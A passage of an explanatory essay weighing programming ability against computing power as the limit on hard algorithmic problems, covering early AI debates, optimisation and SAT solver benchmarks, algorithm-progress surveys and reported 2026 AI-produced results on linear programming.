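# Is Human Programming Ability or Computing Power the Limit on Solving Hard Algorithmic Problems?

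## What it means for programming ability or computing power to be the limit

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, exact enough for a computer to follow. How long a computer takes to solve a problem depends on both the algorithm and the machine, and since the 1950s researchers have disagreed about which of the two limits what computers can do. Some say existing machines could do far more if people knew how to program them. Others answer that progress comes mainly from faster machines and that programmers take too much of the credit. The argument began in artificial intelligence (AI), but it applies to any problem that takes a computer a long time to solve, such as planning an airline's schedule, checking a chip design or choosing a chess move.

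### The early claims

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early statement of the programming view. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked what a machine would need to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He expected engineers to supply whatever advances the job required. He thought a store of 10⁹ binary digits would probably be enough, and the techniques of the day could already provide 10⁷. More speed was probably unnecessary, because the parts of a machine that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Writing the program would be the slow part. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to 1.1 billion digits,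 roughly his figure for the store. Because this was too slow, he proposed writing a much simpler program, modeled on a child's mind, and teaching it.

Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) stated that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. It also granted that the speeds and memories of the day "may be insufficient" for many of the brain's higher functions. The proposal ranked the two obstacles but gave no figures for either.

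Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, did offer figures, and they suggested that computing power was the limit. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) measured power by how fast a system can change from one state to another, in bits per second. He estimated that a human nervous system was about a million times more powerful than the PDP-10, a typical computer at a large AI centre. He compared AI researchers to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane before anyone had a decent engine. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and the refinements can come afterwards. He expected a million dollars to buy the missing power within about ten years.

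Seventeen days later, John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth four, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He argued that even a billion times more processing power might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas of the time, but that the computers of 1976 could reach it if "well enough programmed". Moravec had asserted that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". On Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds to process a single million-pixel picture as thoroughly as the human visual system does, and a newer model would need about 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. He reasoned that anyone with a brute-force program for vision could therefore run it overnight and show the result.

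The argument is a good one, because a slow machine only delays a correct program's answer. But it overlooks the trials needed to write that program. Nobody writes a vision program correctly at the first attempt, and at nine hours a trial, a researcher whose machine runs day and night gets through fewer than a thousand trials a year. McCarthy gave a reason to think that the program was missing. Moravec claimed, among other things, that the shortage of computing power explained why it was missing. McCarthy half agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase.

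Moravec later narrowed his claim. In *Ripples and Puddles* he allowed that reasoning programs might plausibly have sufficient hardware and be missing concepts, but he called that diagnosis "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, pointed out that AI researchers worked on ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s and on ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. Their shrinking budgets offset the fall in prices, and their computers stayed near one million instructions a second until about 1990. Personal computers then went from 10 million instructions a second in 1993 to over 100 million in 1997, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. The timing fits his view, but programs also changed in those years, so the dates cannot show whether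 hardware or programming was responsible.

The best-known modern statement in favor of computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He cites chess, Go, speech and vision, where researchers built their own understanding into programs, which helped for a while. Progress then stalled, and simpler programs that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computation got cheaper. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

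Sutton compares kinds of program by how much they gain from more computation, which is a narrower claim than people sometimes attribute to him. He does not show that the older kinds would have lost on older machines, and he agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. Search and learning are also algorithms, and somebody had to find versions that worked. By his account, the speech researchers' effort proved wasted when computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Turing's remedy for the programming problem, a simple program that learns, is the kind Sutton recommends, and the two could both be right about AI at different times.

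### Running time, growth rate and the binding constraint

Running time is how long a program takes on a given machine with a given input. Computing power, or compute, is the number of operations that a machine or budget can supply. Hardware progress is an increase in operations per second or per dollar while the program stays the same. Algorithmic progress is a decrease in the computation needed to reach the same result on the same hardware, due to better methods. The speed-up factor is the old running time divided by the new one on the same task.

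The binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. The two most important inputs here are compute and research labour, which is the thinking, designing and programming that produces better algorithms. Comparing them requires a common measure of an increase, since one more programmer and one more machine cannot be compared directly. One can double each input or spend the same extra sum on each, and the two methods may give different answers.

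Growth rate is how running time rises with the size of the input, usually written n. For example, a simple method of putting n names in alphabetical order compares every name with every other, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and then merges them into larger ones, takes about n log₂ n steps, where log₂ n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For a million names, log₂ n is about 20, so the simple method takes about 10¹² steps and merge sort takes about 20 million, or about 50,000 times fewer. A computer that performs a million steps a second would need about eleven and a half days for the simple method and 20 seconds for merge sort. Engineers would have to double the computer's speed about 16 times to get the same gain from hardware.

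The figure of 16 doublings applies only to lists of a million names. Merge sort is worth fewer than seven doublings for a thousand names and about 25 for a billion. If each step of the better method takes a hundred times as much work, as happens with elaborate algorithms, the simple method is faster on any list shorter than about a thousand names. Someone whose computer can hold only a few hundred names would then have no use for the better method.

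Faster machines alone help very little with the many problems whose required computation grows far more steeply than n². McCarthy and colleagues described the crudest way to solve a problem whose answers a machine can check, trying every possible answer in order, and wanted a theory of efficiency that would rule it out. With n yes-or-no choices there are 2ⁿ possible answers, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Jaron Lanier's Edge essay *One Half a Manifesto* makes the general point that the computation needed for plenty of problems rises even more steeply than Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips.

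### What "programming ability" can mean

Someone who says programming ability is the limit may mean that nobody knows a better method. Turing and the Dartmouth group had this kind of limit in mind, and overcoming it requires research.

Programmers also often know a better method but do not spend the effort to use it. Moravec wrote that a program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient language of the time, needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as the same program written by hand in machine code, but the machine-code version took longer to design. A firm may know how to speed up its software but buy a faster computer instead of paying someone to tune the software for three months, and that may well be the right choice. As computing gets cheaper, it makes sense to tolerate more of this inefficiency. Bloated, slow software is therefore very weak evidence about whether people *could* do better.

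There may also be no better method to find. For sorting, mathematicians can prove a limit. A million names can stand in 1,000,000! different orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million), and comparing two names at best halves the number of orders still possible, so any method that relies on comparisons needs at least 18.5 million of them for some lists. Merge sort needs 20 million, which is within about 8 percent of that limit. No programmer, however talented, can make it another 50,000 times faster unless somebody changes the problem, for instance by sorting without comparing names or by accepting a roughly sorted list. Moravec complained that AI researchers were looking for methods that needed less computation "even where there is no evidence that they exist".

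For most hard problems nobody has such a tight limit, so the absence of a good method could reflect ignorance or impossibility. The best-known version of this doubt is the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly also has a quick method for finding them. Here "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the answer is no, programmers will never find a quick method that works on every case of the hardest such problems, although they may keep finding methods that work on the cases people care about. If the answer is yes, a quick method exists, but it could still be useless if the power is n to the hundredth. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 28 November 2026) reported rumours of AI results on the question that their owners thought too dangerous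 to publish. Mathematicians cannot check a rumour, and it is no reason to move the problem from one category to the other.

### Why past gains do not settle it

It is useful to know how much of a long stretch of progress came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware, but this does not show which one is the limit. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, made this comparison for fields ranging from chess programs to physics simulation and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

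We can't identify the current limit from the share of past gains that came from algorithms, because the limit depends on what would produce the next gain. Suppose algorithms supplied half of the progress in some field. A few dozen people might have had a run of good ideas that is now over, in which case adding researchers would help little. Or the field might have been badly short of researchers, in which case a few dozen more would help a great deal.

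The average share will also come out too high if people mostly write up the fields where algorithms did well. AI Impacts, a research group that summarised Grace's work, warned that mixed integer programming, one of her six fields, had attracted attention because its performance had improved so much, and that other optimisation problems had a patchier record. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, similarly thought the older literature rested on inadequate data or narrow problems. Their own survey drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

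Finally, gains from programming and gains from computing power may not be independent. If faster machines led people to the better algorithms, crediting the resulting gains to programming gets the cause wrong, even if the gains are measured correctly.

### Hanson's puzzle

The economist Robin Hanson discussed this last possibility in 2013. He had seen some of Grace's results before MIRI published her report, and MIRI's announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, mentions his discussion. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, halving in price every two years, and hardly any other useful product had improved so fast. Yet algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate, within a factor of two.

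Hanson thought this coincidence needed explaining because such different people develop hardware and algorithms. Huge companies make hardware, with a great deal of coordination and in-house research. Algorithms come from many small artisans who watch and copy one another but mostly stick to their own specialized problems.

"Comparable" describes the growth rates of hardware and software gains better than the total gains. In figures that Hanson collected, programs for large sparse systems of equations gained a factor of 10⁴ from hardware and 10⁶ from software over 25 years. Simulations of many bodies attracting one another gained 10⁷ from hardware and 10¹⁰ from software over 30 years. The software exponents are about one and a half times the hardware exponents, so the growth rates are close, but the total gains from software were 100 and 1,000 times larger.

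Of the four explanations he considered, he found it most plausible that hardware drives algorithms. Digital technologies might simply improve faster because they lend themselves to formal reasoning, but many of them don't improve nearly this fast. Better software tools might speed up both kinds of work, but such tools don't figure much in accounts of the two fields. Better algorithms might also make each generation of hardware possible, but he hadn't heard anyone say so.

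Hanson saw two ways in which faster hardware could lead to better algorithms. The first is that decent ideas for algorithms may always be plentiful but hard to explore on a small machine, so faster hardware lets researchers test more of them and find some that are improvements. Moravec had expected this in 1976, when he wrote that more power would let people compare rival schemes by experiment. The computing power used to test ideas, as distinct from running the finished system, is called experiment compute. The second way is that people already know the better algorithm but cannot use it, because its overheads are too heavy for small machines and small problems, as with the sorting method above. If experiments matter most, the invention should come after the hardware, whereas if overheads matter most, it can be decades old by the time anyone adopts it.

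By 2013, processors that do one thing at a time had nearly stopped getting faster, while machines that do many things in parallel were still improving. Hanson therefore predicted from the hardware explanation that parallel algorithms would keep improving at the old rate and that serial ones would improve more slowly. If the explanation is right, progress in algorithms should slow by a comparable amount when limits on power slow parallel hardware. Governments would also do better to subsidise hardware research than algorithm research, since better algorithms would follow better hardware anyway, a bit later. Huge gains from algorithms that improve themselves would be less likely.

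If progress on serial algorithms slowed after serial machines stopped improving, the cause could be either the hardware or a loss of research labour, since researchers move to parallel algorithms when parallel machines are the ones improving. But if serial algorithms kept improving at full speed for many years after serial machines had stalled, that would be strong evidence against computing power being the limit.

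### The two-by-two test

The cleanest way to separate the two sources is to run an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine, then compare the four results. In the sorting example, suppose the old machine performs a million steps a second and the new one a billion. We can then count how many names each combination of program and machine sorts in one second.

| | Old machine | New machine |
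|---|---|---|
| Old program (n² steps) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| New program (n log₂ n steps) | 62,700 | 39.6 million |

From the top left to the bottom right, capacity rises about 40,000-fold, or roughly 15 doublings. The share credited to the algorithm depends on whether the program or the machine changes first. Changing the program first multiplies capacity by 63, or 6 doublings. Changing it after the machine multiplies capacity by 1,250, or 10 doublings. Both calculations are correct. The new program multiplies capacity by 20 times as much on the new machine as on the old one, and that factor of 20 is an interaction between program and machine that can't be credited to either alone.

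The size of the interaction depends on what the experimenter keeps fixed. If the task is always to sort the same million names, the new program is 50,000 times faster on either machine, so the two speed-up factors multiply and there is no interaction. Real programs can show a large interaction even on a fixed task, for example when the new program needs more memory than the old machine has, or needs thousands of processors running at once.

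If the interaction is small and the new program runs far faster even on the old machine, the old machine was good enough and people lacked the method (or had not bothered to write it down as a program). Turing, McCarthy and the Dartmouth group would expect this result. If the new program gains little on the old machine and a great deal on the new one, nobody could have benefited much from it earlier, and any percentage split between algorithms and hardware depends partly on how it is calculated. Such a method is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage over the older method grows with the computation used. Readers discussing *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the forum LessWrong pointed to two recent changes in method that made little difference at first but more and more as hardware and budgets grew.

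The test can show that an old machine could have run the new program, but not that anyone with old machines could have found it. McCarthy's overnight experiment has the same gap. If researchers reached the new program by trying ten thousand variants on fast computers, an old machine might run it well and still have been useless for discovering it. Programs that learn make this problem worse, because months of computation on a modern machine can be stored in the finished program as a table of numbers, and the two-by-two comparison then counts all that computation as programming.

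## Linear and integer programming solvers, and whether they are typical

The review *Operational Research* (2023) defines an optimisation solver as a program that takes a mathematical description of a planning problem and finds the best plan or one close to it. Solvers suit the two-by-two test unusually well because companies have sold them in numbered releases since the late 1980s, and anyone who has kept an old release can run it on a new machine. The figures people quote most often for the programming view come from solvers.

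### How a solver finds a plan

Suppose a workshop makes cabinets and tables. A cabinet takes 6 hours of carpentry and 1 hour of painting, and earns $500. A table takes 4 hours of carpentry and 2 hours of painting, and earns $400. The workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and 6 hours of painting available each week. If it makes x cabinets and y tables in a week, it earns 500x + 400y dollars. The problem is to maximize that amount subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 for carpentry and x + 2y ≤ 6 for painting, with neither x nor y below zero.

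This is a linear program because the earnings and the limits are all sums of fixed multiples of the unknowns. ("Programming" here is an old word for planning.) On a graph, the limits enclose a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). No plan in the region earns more than the best corner, 3 cabinets and 1.5 tables, which earns $2,100.

The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better one, until no neighbouring corner is better. In the workshop example, it goes from (0, 0) to (4, 0), worth $2,000, and then to (3, 1.5), where it stops. Large problems have far too many corners to list, but the method usually visits very few of them. Mathematicians have built artificial problems on which nearly every well-studied rule for choosing the next corner is very slow, and Gil Kalai (2018) treats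 the method's practical success as a puzzle. Interior-point methods, which became serious competitors after Narendra Karmarkar published one in 1984, move through the inside of the region. Each step takes more work than a simplex step, but they need few steps.

If the workshop must finish whole items each week, its plan can't include half a table. A problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program. Airline crew scheduling and vehicle routing are examples, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Approach New Speed Limit for Seminal Problem* (2024). Rounding the fractional answer is not reliable. Rounding up to three cabinets and two tables would take 26 hours of carpentry, more than the workshop has, and rounding down to three cabinets and one table would earn only $1,900. The best whole-number plan is four cabinets and no tables, which earns $2,000.

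A solver can find that plan by branching. It splits the problem into one case with at most one table and another with at least two, then solves each as an ordinary linear program. The first case can earn at most $2,067 and the second at most $1,800. Splitting the first case again, into at most three cabinets and at least four, gives maximums of $1,900 and $2,000. No remaining case can beat $2,000, so the solver stops after solving four linear programs in addition to the original. With many unknowns, the number of cases can double at every split, so the work grows exponentially in the worst case.

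A cutting plane is an extra limit that rules out fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Halving the carpentry limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12. Adding the painting limit gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, so x + y ≤ 4.5. The workshop makes a whole number of items, so x + y ≤ 4. With that limit added, the best corner is (4, 0), and the solver needs only one more linear program instead of the four that branching needed. Presolve simplifies the problem before the solver starts. If the workshop's data also included a rule against making more than ten cabinets, presolve would delete the rule, because there is only enough carpentry time for four.

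Solvers can also leave out constraints until a candidate solution violates them. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that people can now prove a solution optimal for a problem with 10¹⁰ variables and more than 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ constraints. No conceivable computer could write all those constraints down, so faster hardware alone would never have been enough to solve such a problem.

### A benchmark solved 43 million times faster

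The most quoted evidence for the programming view comes from Martin Grötschel, a German optimisation researcher. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, repeated his figures. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Grötschel credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

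The 82-year figure has to be an estimate, since nobody ran the program for that long. The two factors imply the other two results of the two-by-two test. The 1988 program would need about 30 days on the 2003 machine, while the 2003 program would need about 17 hours on the 1988 machine. Better programming therefore clearly helped more than faster hardware, unless the 1988 machine lacked the memory to hold the model, which is quite possible with a model this hard.

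A single model is also a poor sample. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, estimated that between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms sped up the solving of a collection of linear programs by a factor of about 3,300, and faster machines by about 1,600. The gain from algorithms was still larger, but only about twice the gain from machines, compared with 43 times for the single model. The early software offered one version of the simplex method. The later software offered two versions and an interior-point method, and Bixby used whichever was fastest on each model. A model that suits one of the newer methods can therefore gain far more than the average.

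The Council concluded from Grötschel's example that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from processors in many areas. Thompson and Sherry objected that all of its data came from linear solvers, and that nobody had shown that linear solvers resemble other programs.

### Larger gains in integer programming

Mixed-integer solvers improved even more. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on them, cites an estimate that they became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on the same hardware. At that ratio, a problem that took the 1991 program nine days would take the 2015 program about one second. This is equivalent to doubling in speed every 15 months. The paper credits advances in cutting planes, preprocessing, branching rules, heuristics (quick ways of finding a good solution without a guarantee that it is the best) and linear programming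 methods.

Some of these ideas were old. Ralph Gomory published cutting planes in 1958, but for decades most specialists thought his cuts useless in practice, because they converged slowly and rounding errors built up. In the 1990s researchers found that the cuts worked well when a solver added many at once and combined them with branching. At the end of that decade, CPLEX's developers added a backlog of published theory to version 6.5, which produced the largest jump in Bixby's series. So part of the 780,000 came from programmers implementing known methods. Better linear programming codes, and machines fast enough to run them thousands of times per problem, had also made those methods more attractive.

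In its survey of earlier work on solvers, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that Bixby's history of the years 1985 to 1995 found that increased computing power enabled programmers to implement more advanced algorithms. Timings on one fixed machine don't measure this contribution from hardware, which complicates the split between programming and hardware.

The source of the measurements is another reason for caution. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Gurobi's chief executive, who had an incentive to show large progress, designed the benchmark behind a 21-year series of solver gains and did the analysis himself. However, the benchmark's time limit probably makes the gains look smaller than they were. If an old solver is still running when time is up, the benchmark records the limit as its running time, although the solver might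 have needed a hundred times longer.

In a newer comparison, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran solvers from around 2001 against solvers from 2020 and estimated the effect of hardware separately. On average, hardware had become about 20 times faster. Algorithms had improved by a factor of about 9 for linear programs and about 50 for mixed-integer programs, which made the total speed-ups about 180 and 1,000. Over those two decades, hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms to the speed-up in linear programming, but less in mixed-integer programming.

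The results behind these averages are very uneven, and Koch and colleagues think the averages considerably understate the gains from better algorithms. New solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. A speed-up factor needs two running times, so a problem that the old program never finishes has none. Yet users gained most on these problems, because they went from having no proven answer to having one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites Koch and colleagues and a second study for total speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, so the average of 1,000 is at the bottom of the published range. It adds that no single technique explains the gains.

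Progress in linear programming seems to have slowed sharply. By Bixby's figures, algorithms doubled in speed about every 16 months from 1988 to 2004, and machines about every 18 months. By Koch and colleagues' figures, algorithms took about six years to double in speed between 2001 and 2020, and machines a little over four. The exact rates shouldn't be given much weight, because the two studies used different test problems. Still, algorithms and machines slowed down together, as we would expect if Hanson's hardware explanation is right. Algorithms would also have slowed if the field had already used up its best ideas, but that wouldn't explain the slowdown in machines.

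Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once, may restart progress. The simplex method gains little from them because it moves from one corner to the next. To benefit from a GPU, programmers need a different method that mainly multiplies large tables of numbers by lists of numbers. That method may well be slower than simplex on an old processor, so the gain comes from using the new method and the GPU together.

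### A survey of 113 kinds of problem

Solvers have had paying customers, regular releases and decades of full-time developers, so there is good reason to suspect that they are unusual. To find out what is typical, Thompson and Sherry grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem (merge sort and bubble sort both belong to comparison sorting). They kept the 113 families that were discussed in at least one of the 57 textbooks they consulted.

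They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time. By this measure, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. They converted growth rates into speed-up factors by choosing an input size n and dividing the old algorithm's number of steps by the new one's. As with sorting, the gain grows with n. For finding the nearest neighbour of a point, it rises from 15-fold at a hundred points to about 4 million-fold at a hundred million.

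They then converted each family's total gain into an average yearly rate and compared it with the yearly improvement of processors on a standard speed test from 1978 to 2017. They could do this for 110 of the families.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

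Even at a billion items, hardware improved faster than most algorithm families. The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Most of the fast group began with exponential methods and later got polynomial ones, which can make an infeasible problem easy to solve, a gain that better hardware could not have provided.

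Growth rates leave out the work an algorithm does per step, and newer algorithms might need more of it. Thompson and Sherry checked this by counting the actual steps of the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and the speed-ups hardly changed. They admit that the extra work may matter more in the families they could not check, with fast matrix multiplication as the obvious example.

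The families that hardly improved matter most for deciding what the limit is, but the survey doesn't establish why they improved so little. Perhaps few people worked on them, or the known method is already optimal, as merge sort nearly is. Others may remain intractable at these sizes. Thompson and Sherry also found that progress slowed after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 percent of the families already known. They suggest that algorithms may have become optimal, easy discoveries may have become scarce, or researchers may have shifted toward approximate methods, but they don't choose between these explanations.

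The survey's definition of progress also excludes most of the improvement in solvers, because it covers exact algorithms and their worst-case growth rates. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers set the theoretical record for integer programming in the 1980s and made only small improvements until Victor Reis and Thomas Rothvoss found a much faster algorithm in 2023. Thompson and Sherry's measure would therefore show almost no progress from 1991 to 2015, when Bixby measured a 780,000-fold gain, some of the fastest software progress on record. Cutting planes and presolve made solvers enormously faster on the problems customers had, but a sufficiently hard problem could still take exponential time.

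So the survey shows that large gains in guaranteed performance are uncommon and very uneven, but not that solvers are an exception in practical performance, which is what matters to users. Many of its stagnant families may have had practical gains that it was not designed to detect, and others may have had none. To find out, someone would have to keep and time old programs for a random sample of these families, as Bixby did for solvers.

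### Factoring and the other domains in Grace's study

Grace's study lies between the two kinds of evidence. It covered six domains: Boolean satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear and mixed-integer programming solvers) and machine learning. She looked mainly at measured performance instead of worst-case growth rates, and estimated that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. Measured in doublings, linear programming from 2001 to 2020 falls inside that range, at about 73 percent, and mixed-integer programming is above it, at about 130 percent.

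Factoring is a useful check on whether solvers are typical because it has an exact answer and a natural measure of difficulty. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and a common kind of encryption is secure only as long as this is slow for large numbers. In 1994 a team used the quadratic sieve to factor a 129-digit number called RSA-129, with about 1,600 computers lent by volunteers over the internet. Two years later another team factored a 130-digit number with a newer method, the number field sieve, in a fraction of the computing time.

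The running time of the quadratic sieve grows roughly exponentially with the square root of the number of digits, and that of the newer number field sieve with something closer to the cube root. The number field sieve is a scale-dependent innovation, because its heavy overheads make it slower than the quadratic sieve below about a hundred digits.

Factoring records measure algorithmic progress less cleanly than solver benchmarks do, because nobody holds the budget fixed. A team may factor a larger number because it has a better method, faster machines or more volunteers. Similar problems affect several of Grace's domains. All six also have contests, records or commercial benchmarks, which is why she could find data on them, and fields with such measures probably attract more researchers. This probably makes her range too high for algorithms in general, even aside from the attention that mixed-integer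 programming had already drawn.

Grace found that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, whereas Thompson and Sherry found rare, large jumps. The two findings are compatible because benchmark results average many small changes over many problems and so improve steadily, while a growth rate changes only when somebody finds a fundamentally better method.

### The linear programming results of November 2026

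On 24 November 2026 OpenAI posted nine mathematical manuscripts that it attributes to an unnamed internal AI model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes the two that concern linear programming. One disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the distance between corners of a polytope. The other presents an algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee than any before it. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, adds a related result, a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of two-player games of chance.

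The conjecture goes back to Warren Hirsch, who asked in 1957 how many edges separate the two most distant corners of a region. He guessed that for a region with n sides in d dimensions, the distance is never more than n − d. The workshop's region has four sides in two dimensions, so the limit is 2, and no two of its corners are more than two edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's guess in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) with a shape that has 86 sides in 43 dimensions and two corners more than 43 edges apart. This left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says only that the distance never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d.

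The simplex method moves along edges, so the number of steps it takes to reach a corner is at least the distance to that corner, meaning the number of edges on the shortest path. OpenAI's paper constructs shapes whose distances grow faster than any polynomial. If it is right, no rule for choosing the next corner can be fast on every linear program, even one that always takes the shortest path. Programmers would then face a proven limit on any simplex method that moves strictly from corner to corner, as they do with sorting.

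Working solvers move differently. They shift the limits or the costs slightly, which is called perturbation, and they calculate with rounded numbers. The linear programming researcher Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with perturbed limits run in polynomial time, so the new result makes perturbation a provable improvement. She also passes on an AI model's reading of the paper, that the smallest shape it constructs has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Even if that reading is far off, no user will meet such a problem by accident.

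The second manuscript concerns how running time depends on the size of the numbers in a problem. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, but his bound on the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of digits in the data. If the workshop earned $500.0001 per cabinet instead of $500, the problem would have the same unknowns and limits, but the bound would be higher. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound depends only on the number of unknowns and limits. Whether such an algorithm exists for linear programming is the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics. The question was still open in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) proved that short routes to the best plan exist if one may also cut across the region, and noted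 that an algorithm for finding them would settle the question. OpenAI says it has an algorithm that settles the question.

At the end of November, the evidence for both results came mostly from computer checking. Faisal reported on 30 November that OpenAI had formalised key claims of both papers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and that no mathematician had publicly verified or refereed them. Huiberts had not looked at the Hirsch proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate. Kalai treated the results as established and said that Jesús De Loera, another specialist, was planning an online seminar to study them.

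A Lean certificate is strong evidence. The kernel, the small program that does the checking, exists in several independent versions, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But the kernel checks only the statement written in Lean, and a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the paper's claim. This should be fairly easy for the Hirsch result, which is about counting edges. It is harder for an algorithm, where the statement must also define what counts as one operation and how large the intermediate numbers may become. OpenAI's collection also contains manuscripts without any formal check, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's October warning that some of those "could have issues".

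Even a correct strongly polynomial algorithm may not make any solver faster. Working solvers usually store each number to about 16 digits, so users rarely encounter the extra operations for very long numbers that such an algorithm would avoid. Its running time could also be a polynomial with a high exponent or a huge constant. In mixed-integer problems, where most of the difficulty lies, a faster linear programming algorithm would speed up each branch without reducing the number of branches. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, complains more generally that complexity theorists keep solving puzzles about efficiency that their own models created and forget the practical problem.

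Khachiyan's theorem, that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, is the obvious precedent. *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* misled readers about its impact when the news reached the West in October 1979, according to INFORMS's *Revisiting "The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979"* (2026). Despite serious attempts, nobody has produced a version of the ellipsoid method that performs well in practice, and Princeton University's lecture slides *Linear Programming III* include the warning "This is a theoretical result. Do not implement." Programmers had more success with new versions of the simplex method, which had no polynomial-time guarantee.

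The theorem did eventually help solvers, but indirectly. It encouraged researchers to look for a polynomial method that was also fast in practice, and Karmarkar found one five years later. Interior-point methods that developed from his are now standard in commercial solvers and account for part of the gain that Bixby measured. If OpenAI's algorithm is confirmed to be correct, any practical benefit will probably also come from a later method that draws on it.

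## SAT solvers: old programs on new machines

The speed-ups for linear and integer programming rest partly on estimates, because the 1988 program would have taken 82 years to finish. For Boolean satisfiability, another of the six domains in Grace's study, three researchers used a working computer from 1999 to run all four combinations of the two-by-two test.

### Why faster machines help so little

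In a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, the task is to decide whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. Suppose a host may invite any of Ann, Ben and Cleo to dinner. Ann or Ben must come, Ann won't come without Cleo, and Ben and Cleo can't both come. Of the 2³ = 8 possible guest lists, two work: Ann with Cleo, and Ben alone. If Ann also won't come without Ben, and Ben won't come as the only guest, no list works. A SAT solver is a program that tries to find a setting that works or prove that there is none. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software.

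Checking a proposed guest list is quick, even with thousands of guests and rules. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem whose answers are quick to check into a SAT problem. Computer scientists call SAT NP-complete because it has this property and its own answers are quick to check. A quick method for every SAT problem would therefore also solve a vast range of scheduling, routing and design problems quickly, and would settle the P versus NP question. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

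Trying every combination becomes hopeless after a few dozen variables. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second can try every combination of 41 variables in an hour, and doubling its speed adds only one more variable. Hardware therefore can't explain how a solver called Lingeling had, by 2012, solved a planning problem with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million conditions, an example cited in Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

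### How solvers learn from dead ends

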